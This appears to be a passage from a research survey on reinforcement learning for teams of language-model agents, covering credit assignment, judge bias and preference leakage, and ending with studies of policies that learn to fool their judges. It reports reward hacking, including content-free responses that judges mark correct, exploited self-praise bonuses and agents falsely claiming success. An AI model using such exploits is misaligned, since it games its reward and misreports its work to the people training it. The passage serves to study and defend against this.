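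C3 also requires the team to restart from exactly the same point. That works if everything the agents depend on is in their shared text. But if an agent has sent an email or changed a database, restoring the text doesn't undo the change, and the credit estimates are no longer guaranteed to be correct on average.

### Keeping joint training stable

Moonshot's other reason for freezing was that training several agents together can be unstable. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced the instability partly to the shared average that GRPO subtracts from each reward. Not every agent takes part in every attempt, so the team's average can be a poor baseline for a particular agent.

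Suppose a team succeeds in nine of ten attempts, but calls its search agent only in the two hardest, one of which fails. The group's mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0.3. The search agent gets an advantage of +0.33 for the success and −3 for the failure, so training mostly pushes against whatever it wrote. Feng, Zheng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's update grows roughly in proportion to:

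(agent's variance + (agent's mean − group mean)²) ÷ group variance

This ratio is 4.6 for the search agent. Dr. MAS brings it to 1 by using the mean and standard deviation of the attempts in which that agent took part, counting an attempt once for each time the agent acted:

agent's advantage = (reward − agent's mean) ÷ agent's standard deviation

The search agent's advantages are now +1 and −1. This fixes the size of the updates but doesn't show which agents helped, because all the agents in an attempt still receive the same reward.

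Feng, Zheng and colleagues tested a solver and verifier on mathematics, and a team of three on questions that require searching. The table shows average accuracy over 16 answers per question. "Shared" means one model plays every role.

| Task and model size | Single agent, GRPO | Shared, GRPO | Shared, Dr. MAS | Separate, GRPO | Separate, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 55.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
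| Mathematics, 8B | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, 3B | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, 7B | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

Feng, Zheng and colleagues report a 15.2% relative improvement for search with Dr. MAS, but much of it comes from preventing one collapse. In that case, the worst one, three separate 7B models trained with GRPO learned to stop calling the search agent, and accuracy fell to 28.0%. Without that case, the improvement is about 5%, similar to the 5.6% in mathematics.

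These results weaken the argument that developers must freeze sub-agents to keep training stable, at least for teams of two or three agents. They give only mixed support to Hong and colleagues' preference for separate models, which outperformed a shared model in three of the four Dr. MAS comparisons and did worse in the fourth.

### Frozen and trained sub-agents compared

Hong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether freezing some agents during training limits a team's performance. At Ant Group, they built a team of AI agents for research tasks, with a main agent that plans and answers and a sub-agent that searches and reads web pages. Each began as a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. Both agents first learned the required output format on easy questions. They were then either both trained on harder questions, or only the main agent was trained and the sub-agent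 was frozen.

Their method, M-GRPO, gives the two agents different rewards:

main agent = 0.1 × valid format + 0.9 × correct answer

sub-agent = 0.1 × valid format + 0.4 × correct team answer + 0.5 × quality of its own work

A language model judges the quality of the sub-agent's work. If the format is invalid, the sub-agent receives no reward. Excellent work in a failed attempt receives 0.6, slightly more than the 0.5 given for worthless work in a successful one. Hong and colleagues consider this balance crucial. Giving more weight to the team's answer would penalise good work for mistakes elsewhere, while giving more weight to the quality of the sub-agent's own work could teach it to impress the judge without helping the team.

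M-GRPO compares each agent's reward only with rewards for the same role, and again divides by the standard deviation. The main agent has eight attempts per question to compare. The number of sub-agent calls varies between attempts, so M-GRPO randomly repeats or drops calls until each attempt has eight, or 64 per question.

Training both agents worked better than training only the main agent on all three benchmarks, GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, and the lead was consistent across checkpoints taken every 25 steps. Both teams did better than a single agent trained with GRPO.

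This supports joint training, but the comparison changed two things at once. The trained sub-agent learned from the judge's verdicts on its work, while the team with a frozen sub-agent never used them. Some of the gain may come from the judge and not from joint training. Hong and colleagues averaged three test runs per checkpoint, which reduces noise in the testing but doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Training the two separate models jointly used two clusters of 32 processors, one for each agent.

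The experiment also had only one kind of sub-agent. Assigning credit is harder when an orchestrator directs a hundred sub-agents, so Moonshot's choice to freeze them could still be right at that scale.

### Agents that score their teammates

The judge in M-GRPO is outside the team, but the checker can also be a member of the team and be trained with it. *MarsRL* (2025) trains a Solver, a Verifier and a Corrector together. The Solver writes a solution, the Verifier reports any errors in it, and the Corrector revises it. The Verifier then checks the revision, and the two alternate until they meet a stopping condition. MarsRL treats the Verifier's first check and later checks as separate roles because original and revised solutions look quite different, and it splits the Corrector's role in the same way.

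A trained verifier needs a reward that reflects its own work. In the Dr. MAS mathematics team, the verifier either accepts a solution or requests another round, and it shares the solver's reward. If the solver is right 60% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything earns an average of 0.6 without checking anything. To earn more, its requests for another round have to turn some wrong answers into right ones, and the shared reward doesn't show how much of that improvement came from the verifier rather than the solver.

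*CoMAS* (2025) trains agents without an outside reward, which makes it attractive for tasks that have no answer key. Agents propose solutions, evaluate one another's proposals and score them. A model judge turns the discussion into rewards, and reinforcement learning updates each agent. The trained agents consistently did better than untrained ones, and results improved with more agents and more varied ones. Removing the rewards based on interaction led to collapse and reward hacking. But the central comparison is with untrained agents, so it doesn't show that peer rewards can replace a reliable outside check.

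Zhang describes the danger of "verifier collusion", in which a judge and a policy from the same model family drift together until the judge's reward carries no information. Most of the remedies in Zhang's survey detect the drift but don't prevent it. Li and colleagues take a more cautious approach in SEPO, their second method. Agents evaluate themselves and each other, but the outside result remains the dominant part of the reward, so teammates' opinions mainly affect how credit is divided.

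### Sub-agents that correct the orchestrator

Sub-agents can also help train an orchestrator without being trained themselves. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026), Feng, Li and colleagues let a sub-agent pause its work and ask for a change. If the orchestrator has assigned a task but left out a necessary tool, the sub-agent can report that it is stuck and request the tool, with evidence. The orchestrator can change the sub-agent's goal, context, tools or step limit, and the sub-agent continues with its memory intact. When the researchers took tools away from sub-agents partway through a task, the system recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps.

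These requests also show where the orchestrator made mistakes. The training method first asks a copy of the orchestrator's base model whether the orchestrator's earlier decision caused the problem. For example, the orchestrator would be at fault if it gave a vague instruction, but not if the user changed the task halfway through. If the orchestrator was at fault, the copy writes a hint about what the orchestrator should have done.

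The orchestrator then acts as its own teacher. With the hint in its context, it assigns higher probability to better decisions. Training moves its decisions without the hint toward its decisions with it:

loss = outcome loss + λ × gap between decisions without and with the hint

The outcome loss is the negative of the final reward multiplied by the sum of the log-probabilities of the orchestrator's decisions, so lowering it makes the decisions in successful attempts more likely. The second term, weighted by λ, measures the gap using reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It applies only to decisions that caused a problem.

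The table compares orchestrators trained from Qwen3.5-9B, all of which first imitated expert examples. AOrchestra, the system from the previous section that creates one sub-agent at a time, has no such requests. GAIA2 is a benchmark in which circumstances can change during a task.

| System and training | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra, outcomes only | 72.7% | 40.0% |
| With sub-agent requests, outcomes only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
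| With sub-agent requests, hints only | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| With sub-agent requests, outcomes and hints | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Adding hints to outcomes raised success by 1.8 points on GAIA and 3.1 on GAIA2. The difference between the first two rows is larger, at 3.4 and 6.1 points, which suggests that letting sub-agents speak up during the task helped more than learning from what they said.

Feng, Li and colleagues train only the orchestrator, but their sub-agents still report problems and influence its decisions. Better communication may therefore provide some of the benefit that advocates of joint training expect from training sub-agents. But it can't teach a sub-agent a skill it lacks, and it depends on the sub-agent noticing that something is wrong.

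### Gaps in the evidence

Few studies have tested these methods, and most used small teams. Zhang's survey includes 51 works that deal directly with teams of language models and 33 supporting references. By Zhang's count, 23 works assigned reward or credit to individual agents, ten to roles, eight to the orchestrator, five to turns and two to messages. C3 was the only one that estimated what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message. Zhang chose the works by hand, so these counts don't measure the whole field.

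Zhang also found no published method that combines credit at all these levels. Combining them could count the same contribution twice, for example by rewarding a useful message once for its wording and again for the decision to ask for it. Shapley values have a further problem in systems like Moonshot's, because they are defined for a fixed team and the orchestrator decides how many agents exist.

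Most academic methods in the survey also trained on much shorter attempts than Moonshot describes, up to about 100 steps, while Moonshot reports up to 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5. Zhang therefore warns that the published results may overstate how well these methods would assign credit at Moonshot's scale. WideSeek-R1, which trains a lead agent and parallel sub-agents together, tests wider teams but is still smaller than Moonshot's system.

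None of the methods in Zhang's May survey explicitly trained the decision to stop, so these systems stop at a fixed step limit or when an outside check finds the right answer. In the October system from Feng, Li and colleagues, the orchestrator can stop a sub-agent or finish the task, and the final reward trains those choices along with all the others. The system has no separate reward for stopping at the right time, so an orchestrator that finds the answer early and keeps searching can earn the same final reward as one that stops.

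## Does a judge favour its own kind?

A judge is often closely related to the policy it scores. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 even score some of their own outputs during training. A judge can err in three ways. It may overrate its own outputs or those of its model family (*self-preference*). It may share the policy's blind spots and miss the mistakes the policy is most likely to make. Or it may favour a model from another family because that model was trained on text the judge wrote (*preference leakage*).

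Hiding who wrote an answer might reduce a judge's self-preference, but won't help it notice a false claim it would also have made.

### Separating bias from quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Self-preference bias is therefore the gap between the judge's score for its own answers and an independent measure of their quality. For example, if a judge prefers its own answers to a rival's 70% of the time, and they are better 60% of the time according to ground truth, the bias is 10 percentage points.

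Those 10 points are the net of two kinds of error. Of 100 comparisons, the judge might wrongly pick itself in 15 of the 40 it should have lost, and wrongly pick the rival in 5 of the 60 it should have won. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors and studies the judge's undeserved wins.

Early work linked such wins to self-recognition. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that three language models could each recognise their own text more often than chance. When fine-tuning made a model better or worse at this, its preference for its own text rose or fell roughly in proportion.

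But a judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, against the same opponent. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, authorship isn't the reason. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. When they repeated the 2024 experiment on one set of news summaries, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 47.2% of the time, but it picked other models' inferior summaries 22.8 percentage points more often.

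The remaining 10.4% is uneven, and larger models tend to show more of it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers. That figure comes from only 50 questions.

Judges also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues had judges from four open model families make 9,312 comparisons of answers from those families. No judge saw its own answers, and any answers from its own family came from a larger or smaller model. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counted as half a win.

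| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(Awuni and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.) The measured bias depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other families' answers 50.1%, so it looks unbiased on its own. Its bias appears only when its scores are compared with those of the other judges, which scored the same Yi answers lower. Comparing the Qwen judge's scores across families makes it look twice as biased as it is, because Qwen's answers were the best.

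Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. They assigned each token of a relative's answer about twice the probability of a token from another family. Accounting for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference. Answer order was a larger problem, unrelated to family. Swapping the two answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

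### Judges that read an agent's whole attempt

Most of this work concerns single written answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measured self-preference against the scores of three outside models, left agent tasks to future research. Several 2026 studies have since looked at agent tasks, with mixed results.

*GAUGE* (2026) compared two judges on transcripts of agents dealing with simulated users. The Claude Opus 4.8 judge scored Claude agents higher than the GPT-5.5 judge did, and the difference between the judges' scores was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. The judges therefore treated model families differently, but either judge could be the biased one. They still ranked the agents in nearly the same order (correlation 0.92). *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) studied agents that handle complaints, and each of its four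 judges gave the largest advantage to its own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much weaker for GPT-5.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found no clear favouritism. Its judges read whole runs of agents building machine-learning models and decided whether each agent had cheated by using a planted shortcut. A Claude judge accused Claude agents of cheating 0.82 points less often than expected, and a GPT judge accused GPT agents 2.51 points more often than expected. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. GLM-5.2, whose family had no agents in the test, judged all 1,258 runs again and agreed with the two judges 93.5% and 96.4% of the time.

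The evidence available to the judges may explain the difference. The BaitBench judges saw each solution's score on data hidden from the agent, which is strong evidence of whether the agent cheated. A seven-point rating of how well an agent served a customer depends more on the judge's taste.

Differences in how hard attempts are to judge can also look like bias. In *PADMÉ* (2026), gpt-oss-120b was 9.1 points more accurate when it judged its own attempts than when it judged others', while nemotron-lightning-3.5 was 15.7 points less accurate. But the average accuracy of all 25 judges was 74.9% on gpt-oss-120b's attempts and 65.1% on nemotron-lightning-3.5's, so nemotron-lightning-3.5's attempts were harder to judge.

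There is less evidence on judges that use tools. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave such judges misleading notes about agents' attempts. On two sets of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Sonnet 4.6 judge abandoned correct verdicts less often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. They call this consistent with self-preference, but the attempts may instead have been easier for Sonnet to follow. A cleaner test would give judges from several families the same tools, have each judge every family's attempts, and use a program to determine the correct verdicts.

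### Shared blind spots

Two models make the same mistakes more often if they learned from similar data. To measure this, one has to allow for chance. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5

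Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement. They had nine models judge answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

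Errors that the judge and the policy share are a particular problem in training. If both tend to give the same wrong date for an event, the judge passes attempts with that date and may fail the one attempt with the right date, so training makes the mistake more common.

Choosing a judge from another model family may help less than one would hope. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They studied models from 2024, but a more recent test of code review also had discouraging results. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations written by all ten, half of them wrong. The Claude, GLM and Kimi reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, while the GPT reviewers rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. For every reviewer, the acceptance rate for correct code was at most 15 percentage points above the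 rate for wrong code. The families differed in strictness, but none could reliably tell correct code from wrong code. The reviewers may have lacked the information they needed, so shared blind spots aren't the only possible cause.

### Preference leakage

A policy can pick up a judge's preferences even if the two models are unrelated. Developers often fine-tune a model on text from a stronger one, then use the stronger model or a relative of it as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases: the model that writes the data and the judge are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

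To test the first link, Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models, the teachers, judge the students in pairs. For each student in a pair, they calculated how far its win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and the excess is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students.

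| Teachers and judges | Student: Mistral-7B | Student: Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row don't prove that those judges were fair. The score compares two judges with each other, so it would also be near zero if GPT-4o and Llama shared a bias towards both students. Leakage grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data and was worst on subjective questions.

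For agents, the risk arises when a policy first imitates a strong model's attempts and then trains on the same model's verdicts. A developer would miss it by checking only that the judge and the policy have different base models.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

These studies mostly compare how a judge treats different models. In GRPO, every attempt in a group comes from the same policy, so a bias has a different effect.

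If a judge adds the same bonus to every attempt, the group's mean rises by that amount and the advantages stay the same. A bonus for particular habits does change the advantages when only some attempts receive it. In the example below, the judge favours attempts that end with a summary in its own style, as attempts 2 and 4 do. Each advantage is simply the attempt's score minus the group's mean.

| Attempt | Real quality | Advantage with no bias | With +0.1 for every attempt | With +0.3 for the judge's style |
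|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 2 (judge's style) | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| 4 (judge's style) | 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

With the style bonus, training reinforces attempt 2 more than attempt 1, even though attempt 1 is better. Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse, since it scales up even a 0.01 style bonus when the attempts are otherwise equally good.

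Even a constant bonus is a problem if the reward is pass or fail. Suppose an attempt needs 0.7 to pass. Adding 0.1 to every score makes attempt 2 pass as well, so two attempts pass instead of one.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's hidden preference can reach a policy this way. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal, such as elephants. The reward for each list was the probability the judge gave it. The students never saw the animal's name, and each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal.

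After 80 steps of GRPO, the students had moved toward their judge's animal in 17 of the 46 valid combinations of student, judge type, list type and animal pair. The median shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by only about 6%, and the animal a student named changed in only two combinations. Kim and Choi tested the cause of the shift in two combinations, and the effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the twin judges differed, which was a few per cent of the reward's variance. In another test, replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of attempts within each group was enough to pass on the preference.

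Judges from the other family didn't produce a detectable shift in any combination, and neither did larger judges, even those from the student's own family. Kim and Choi also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, these judges had shifted the students in six of twelve combinations, but in two of the six the shift was away from the judge's preference.

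Kim and Choi have come closest to measuring the group effect directly, but they planted the preferences, and their judges scored by probability instead of writing verdicts. In two other experiments, researchers trained policies with ordinary judges and found that the judge's family mattered little. *DRT* (2026) repeated a full training run on visual reasoning with four judges, and the final accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 67.5%. When judges from other families scored the same attempts as the Qwen judge, their rewards correlated with its rewards at about 0.94, and the advantages correlated at about 0.89. The judges worked from a rubric and a reference solution, which limited the influence of taste. In *QUBRIC* (2026), three judges also produced policies of similar quality, but the Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and this habit bonus carried over into the policy it trained, which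 ran into the length limit more often.

Judges that reward familiar text can also reinforce what the student already tends to write. Training mostly had this effect in Kim and Choi's experiment, because the judge's scores were almost identical to the probabilities the student gave its own lists. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), which used another model's probabilities as the reward, a verifier from a different family worked better than one from the same family. According to *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), the reward follows the policy's own confidence less closely when a model acts as judge than when answers are rewarded for matching the policy's most common one. It can still follow that confidence closely on wrong attempts, where this does the most harm.

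None of these experiments trained a tool-using agent on verdicts from a tool-using judge. The effect of natural self-preference on that kind of training is still unmeasured.

### Using another family or a panel

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from another model family. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of 116 programming problems alone, 84.5% after reviewing its own drafts, and 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. Claude's review led to six more solved problems than self-review did, but this may be just because Claude is a better reviewer. Neither reviewer improved Claude's drafts.

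A developer can also keep a related judge and check its scores with an unrelated one. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) used a Qwen judge to train a Qwen policy to act as a caregiver, then had DeepSeek-V3.2 rescore some of the trained policy's attempts. Such a check can reveal biases specific to Qwen, but not mistakes that both judges make.

Panels have the same limit. If one of three judges adds 0.06 for its own family, the panel's average bonus is only 0.02, but an error that all three make passes through in full. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how common such errors are, using nine judges from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labeled each item. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

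effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide fewer than 2.6 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer might not know in advance which judge was best. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports a similar limit of 1.4 to 2 effective votes and little benefit beyond three judges.

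The mix of model families on the panel still affects the outcome. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

Running several large judges on every attempt would also take a lot of compute during training. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one 14-billion-parameter model to write out a panel's discussion. They first had several strong models evaluate pairs of chatbot answers independently, discuss their disagreements and, if necessary, pass the case to a final judge. In one example, five shirts take four hours to dry in the sun, and both answers say twenty would take sixteen hours. One panelist points out that the shirts dry at the same time, and the panel settles on a tie because both answers are wrong.

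Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched a human label and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to imitate them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts, useful changes of mind, efficient discussion and the right format. The resulting model, JudgePanel, scored 91.3% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better answer. The real panel scored 94.5%, but it has 260 billion parameters and takes about twice as long.

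Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on the panel's discussions scored 83.8% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors, compared with 78.6% for one trained only on majority votes. JudgePanel was also more consistent than most other judges when the order of the two answers was swapped. But the main experiments don't test for self-preference, and JudgePanel's panelists are all the same model, so they can disagree and still share the same blind spots. The human labels may be a better safeguard than the discussion format, since they were used to remove discussions in which the real panel had agreed on the wrong answer.

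### Hiding the author and gathering evidence

Names can bias a judge, and they are easy to remove from attempts. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models judge selections instead of written text, so that style gave no clue to the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When the selections were labeled, judges raised scores for those labeled as their own and lowered scores for those labeled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

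Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling a model it had written something made little difference to its rating. But models rated their work higher when they judged it in the conversation where they had produced it than when they saw it in a fresh one, and the increase was larger for bad work. A judge should therefore start with a clean context, even if it is the same model as the policy. A clean context does not remove the policy's habits from the attempt itself, though, and in Kim and Choi's experiment plain numbers were enough to carry a preference.

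Tools could help with all three problems, since a test result doesn't depend on who wrote the code, but only if the judge uses the evidence properly. Brown and colleagues gave four judges tools to run code, inspect files and query databases, then added a false note claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the attempt anyway. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. This bias is deference to a supposed expert rather than self-preference, but it shows that a bias can still decide the verdict after a judge has gathered evidence.

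Judges with tools also sometimes test the wrong thing. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews. In 168 of them, it first replaced the program under review with its own corrected version and ran only that version. It caught every faulty program but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

Reviewers catch somewhat more errors when they use more effort. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude 5.5 models review 55 patches that passed a benchmark's tests but were counted as wrong because they failed stricter ones. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted a smaller share. Some of the patches may have been acceptable, because for 32 of them the original request may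 not require what the stricter tests check.

Evidence from outside the judge helped more. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave six reviewers the results of official tests on coding agents' work. Five caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer good ones, and two judged all 122 attempts correctly. When the reviewers received organised but unchecked evidence instead, they caught more faults but rejected more good work. The tasks that most need a judge usually lack official tests, so a developer who wants this benefit needs another check that neither the judge nor the policy wrote.

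## Do agents learn to fool the judges that train them?

Many of a judge's mistakes don't depend on who wrote the attempt, and a policy can learn to exploit them without intending to deceive anyone.

The result is *over-optimisation*, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the real quality of the work levels off or falls. Researchers can detect it only if they also measure quality with a measure that isn't used in training.

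### The original curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect with learned reward models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the policy's "gold" score, the score given by the large model.

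The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues related it to the policy's distance from its starting point, d, which is the square root of the KL divergence between the two. They fitted one formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-N, quality peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain would be gone by d = 4. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks where log d = (α ÷ β) − 1.

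Larger reward models and more training data each improved gold scores, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of data. Penalizing drift from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues also showed that simple random noise in the reward would make the gold score rise more slowly than the small model's score, but would never make it fall. The fall therefore suggests that the reward has other errors, such as ones a policy can learn to trigger.

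### The same curve with model judges

The pattern also appears with judges that apply a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini's score had reached 72%, and the gap between the two scores had grown from 29 points to 44. On science questions, Claude's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

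A judge that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount can't produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve without changing its shape. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the policy changes, so its score can't be treated as ground truth either.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how much of a policy's newly earned credit was undeserved. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, three leading models from different companies checked the rubric criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met. A credit counted as undeserved only if all three models rejected it.

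With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. Before training, this judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, so its initial accuracy did little to predict the rise. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed on 92%. With that judge, the wrong share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

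Both judges made the same three kinds of error, each about a third of the total. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied content as stated, or counted content on the same topic as a match. Using a better judge for training also didn't fix the rubric's flaws. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, strong judges still preferred the trained policy if they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one if they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

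The time a policy takes to find a judge's weakness varies widely. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known preferences in a judge by adding a bonus for one feature, such as certain words or self-praise. A small Qwen policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

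Exploitation began by step 116 in the three runs where the feature was already at least about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and after step 300 in the three where it was more clearly associated with bad answers. A short trial run would have missed the later cases. Exploitation could also leave the policy worse than it was before training. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without a bonus for self-praise, and 36.1% after training with one.

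There is less evidence about judges that use tools. VeriCUA's judge stayed fairly accurate while its policy trained, but one run on 206 tasks is weak evidence about what would happen in much longer training.

### Answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest known exploit, which was discovered when a training run collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B was judging a policy's answers by comparing them with reference solutions. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only generic opening phrases, but the judge kept marking them correct.

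The researchers then tried ten responses with no content on other judges. On one mixed set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%, GPT-4o 10.4%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. On another set, o1 accepted one of the responses 10.8% of the time. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably prevent this.

Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences, labeled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary judgments. The retrained judges almost never accepted a response without content, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on real answers. But this defence only covers a known weakness, and somebody had to notice the failed run first. Newer judges may resist this trick, although developers often train with small judges that use less compute, because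 the judge has to grade every attempt.

### Confident claims and strict votes

An agent can also mislead a judge by claiming that it succeeded. Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) studied this in *ZeroGUI*, using agents that operate desktop software. They labeled a set of attempts by hand, tested several versions of a judge on them, and trained a separate policy with each version. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, read screenshots and had no tools.

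The table shows how many attempts each version would pass for every 100 that really succeeded, calculated from the reported precision and recall. The last column is the trained policy's success rate on everyday OSWorld tasks.

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees screenshots and the agent's own statements | 75 | 94 | 24.0% |
| Sees screenshots only | 62 | 53 | 25.6% |
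| Sees screenshots only, must say yes four times out of four | 51 | 32 | 27.2% |

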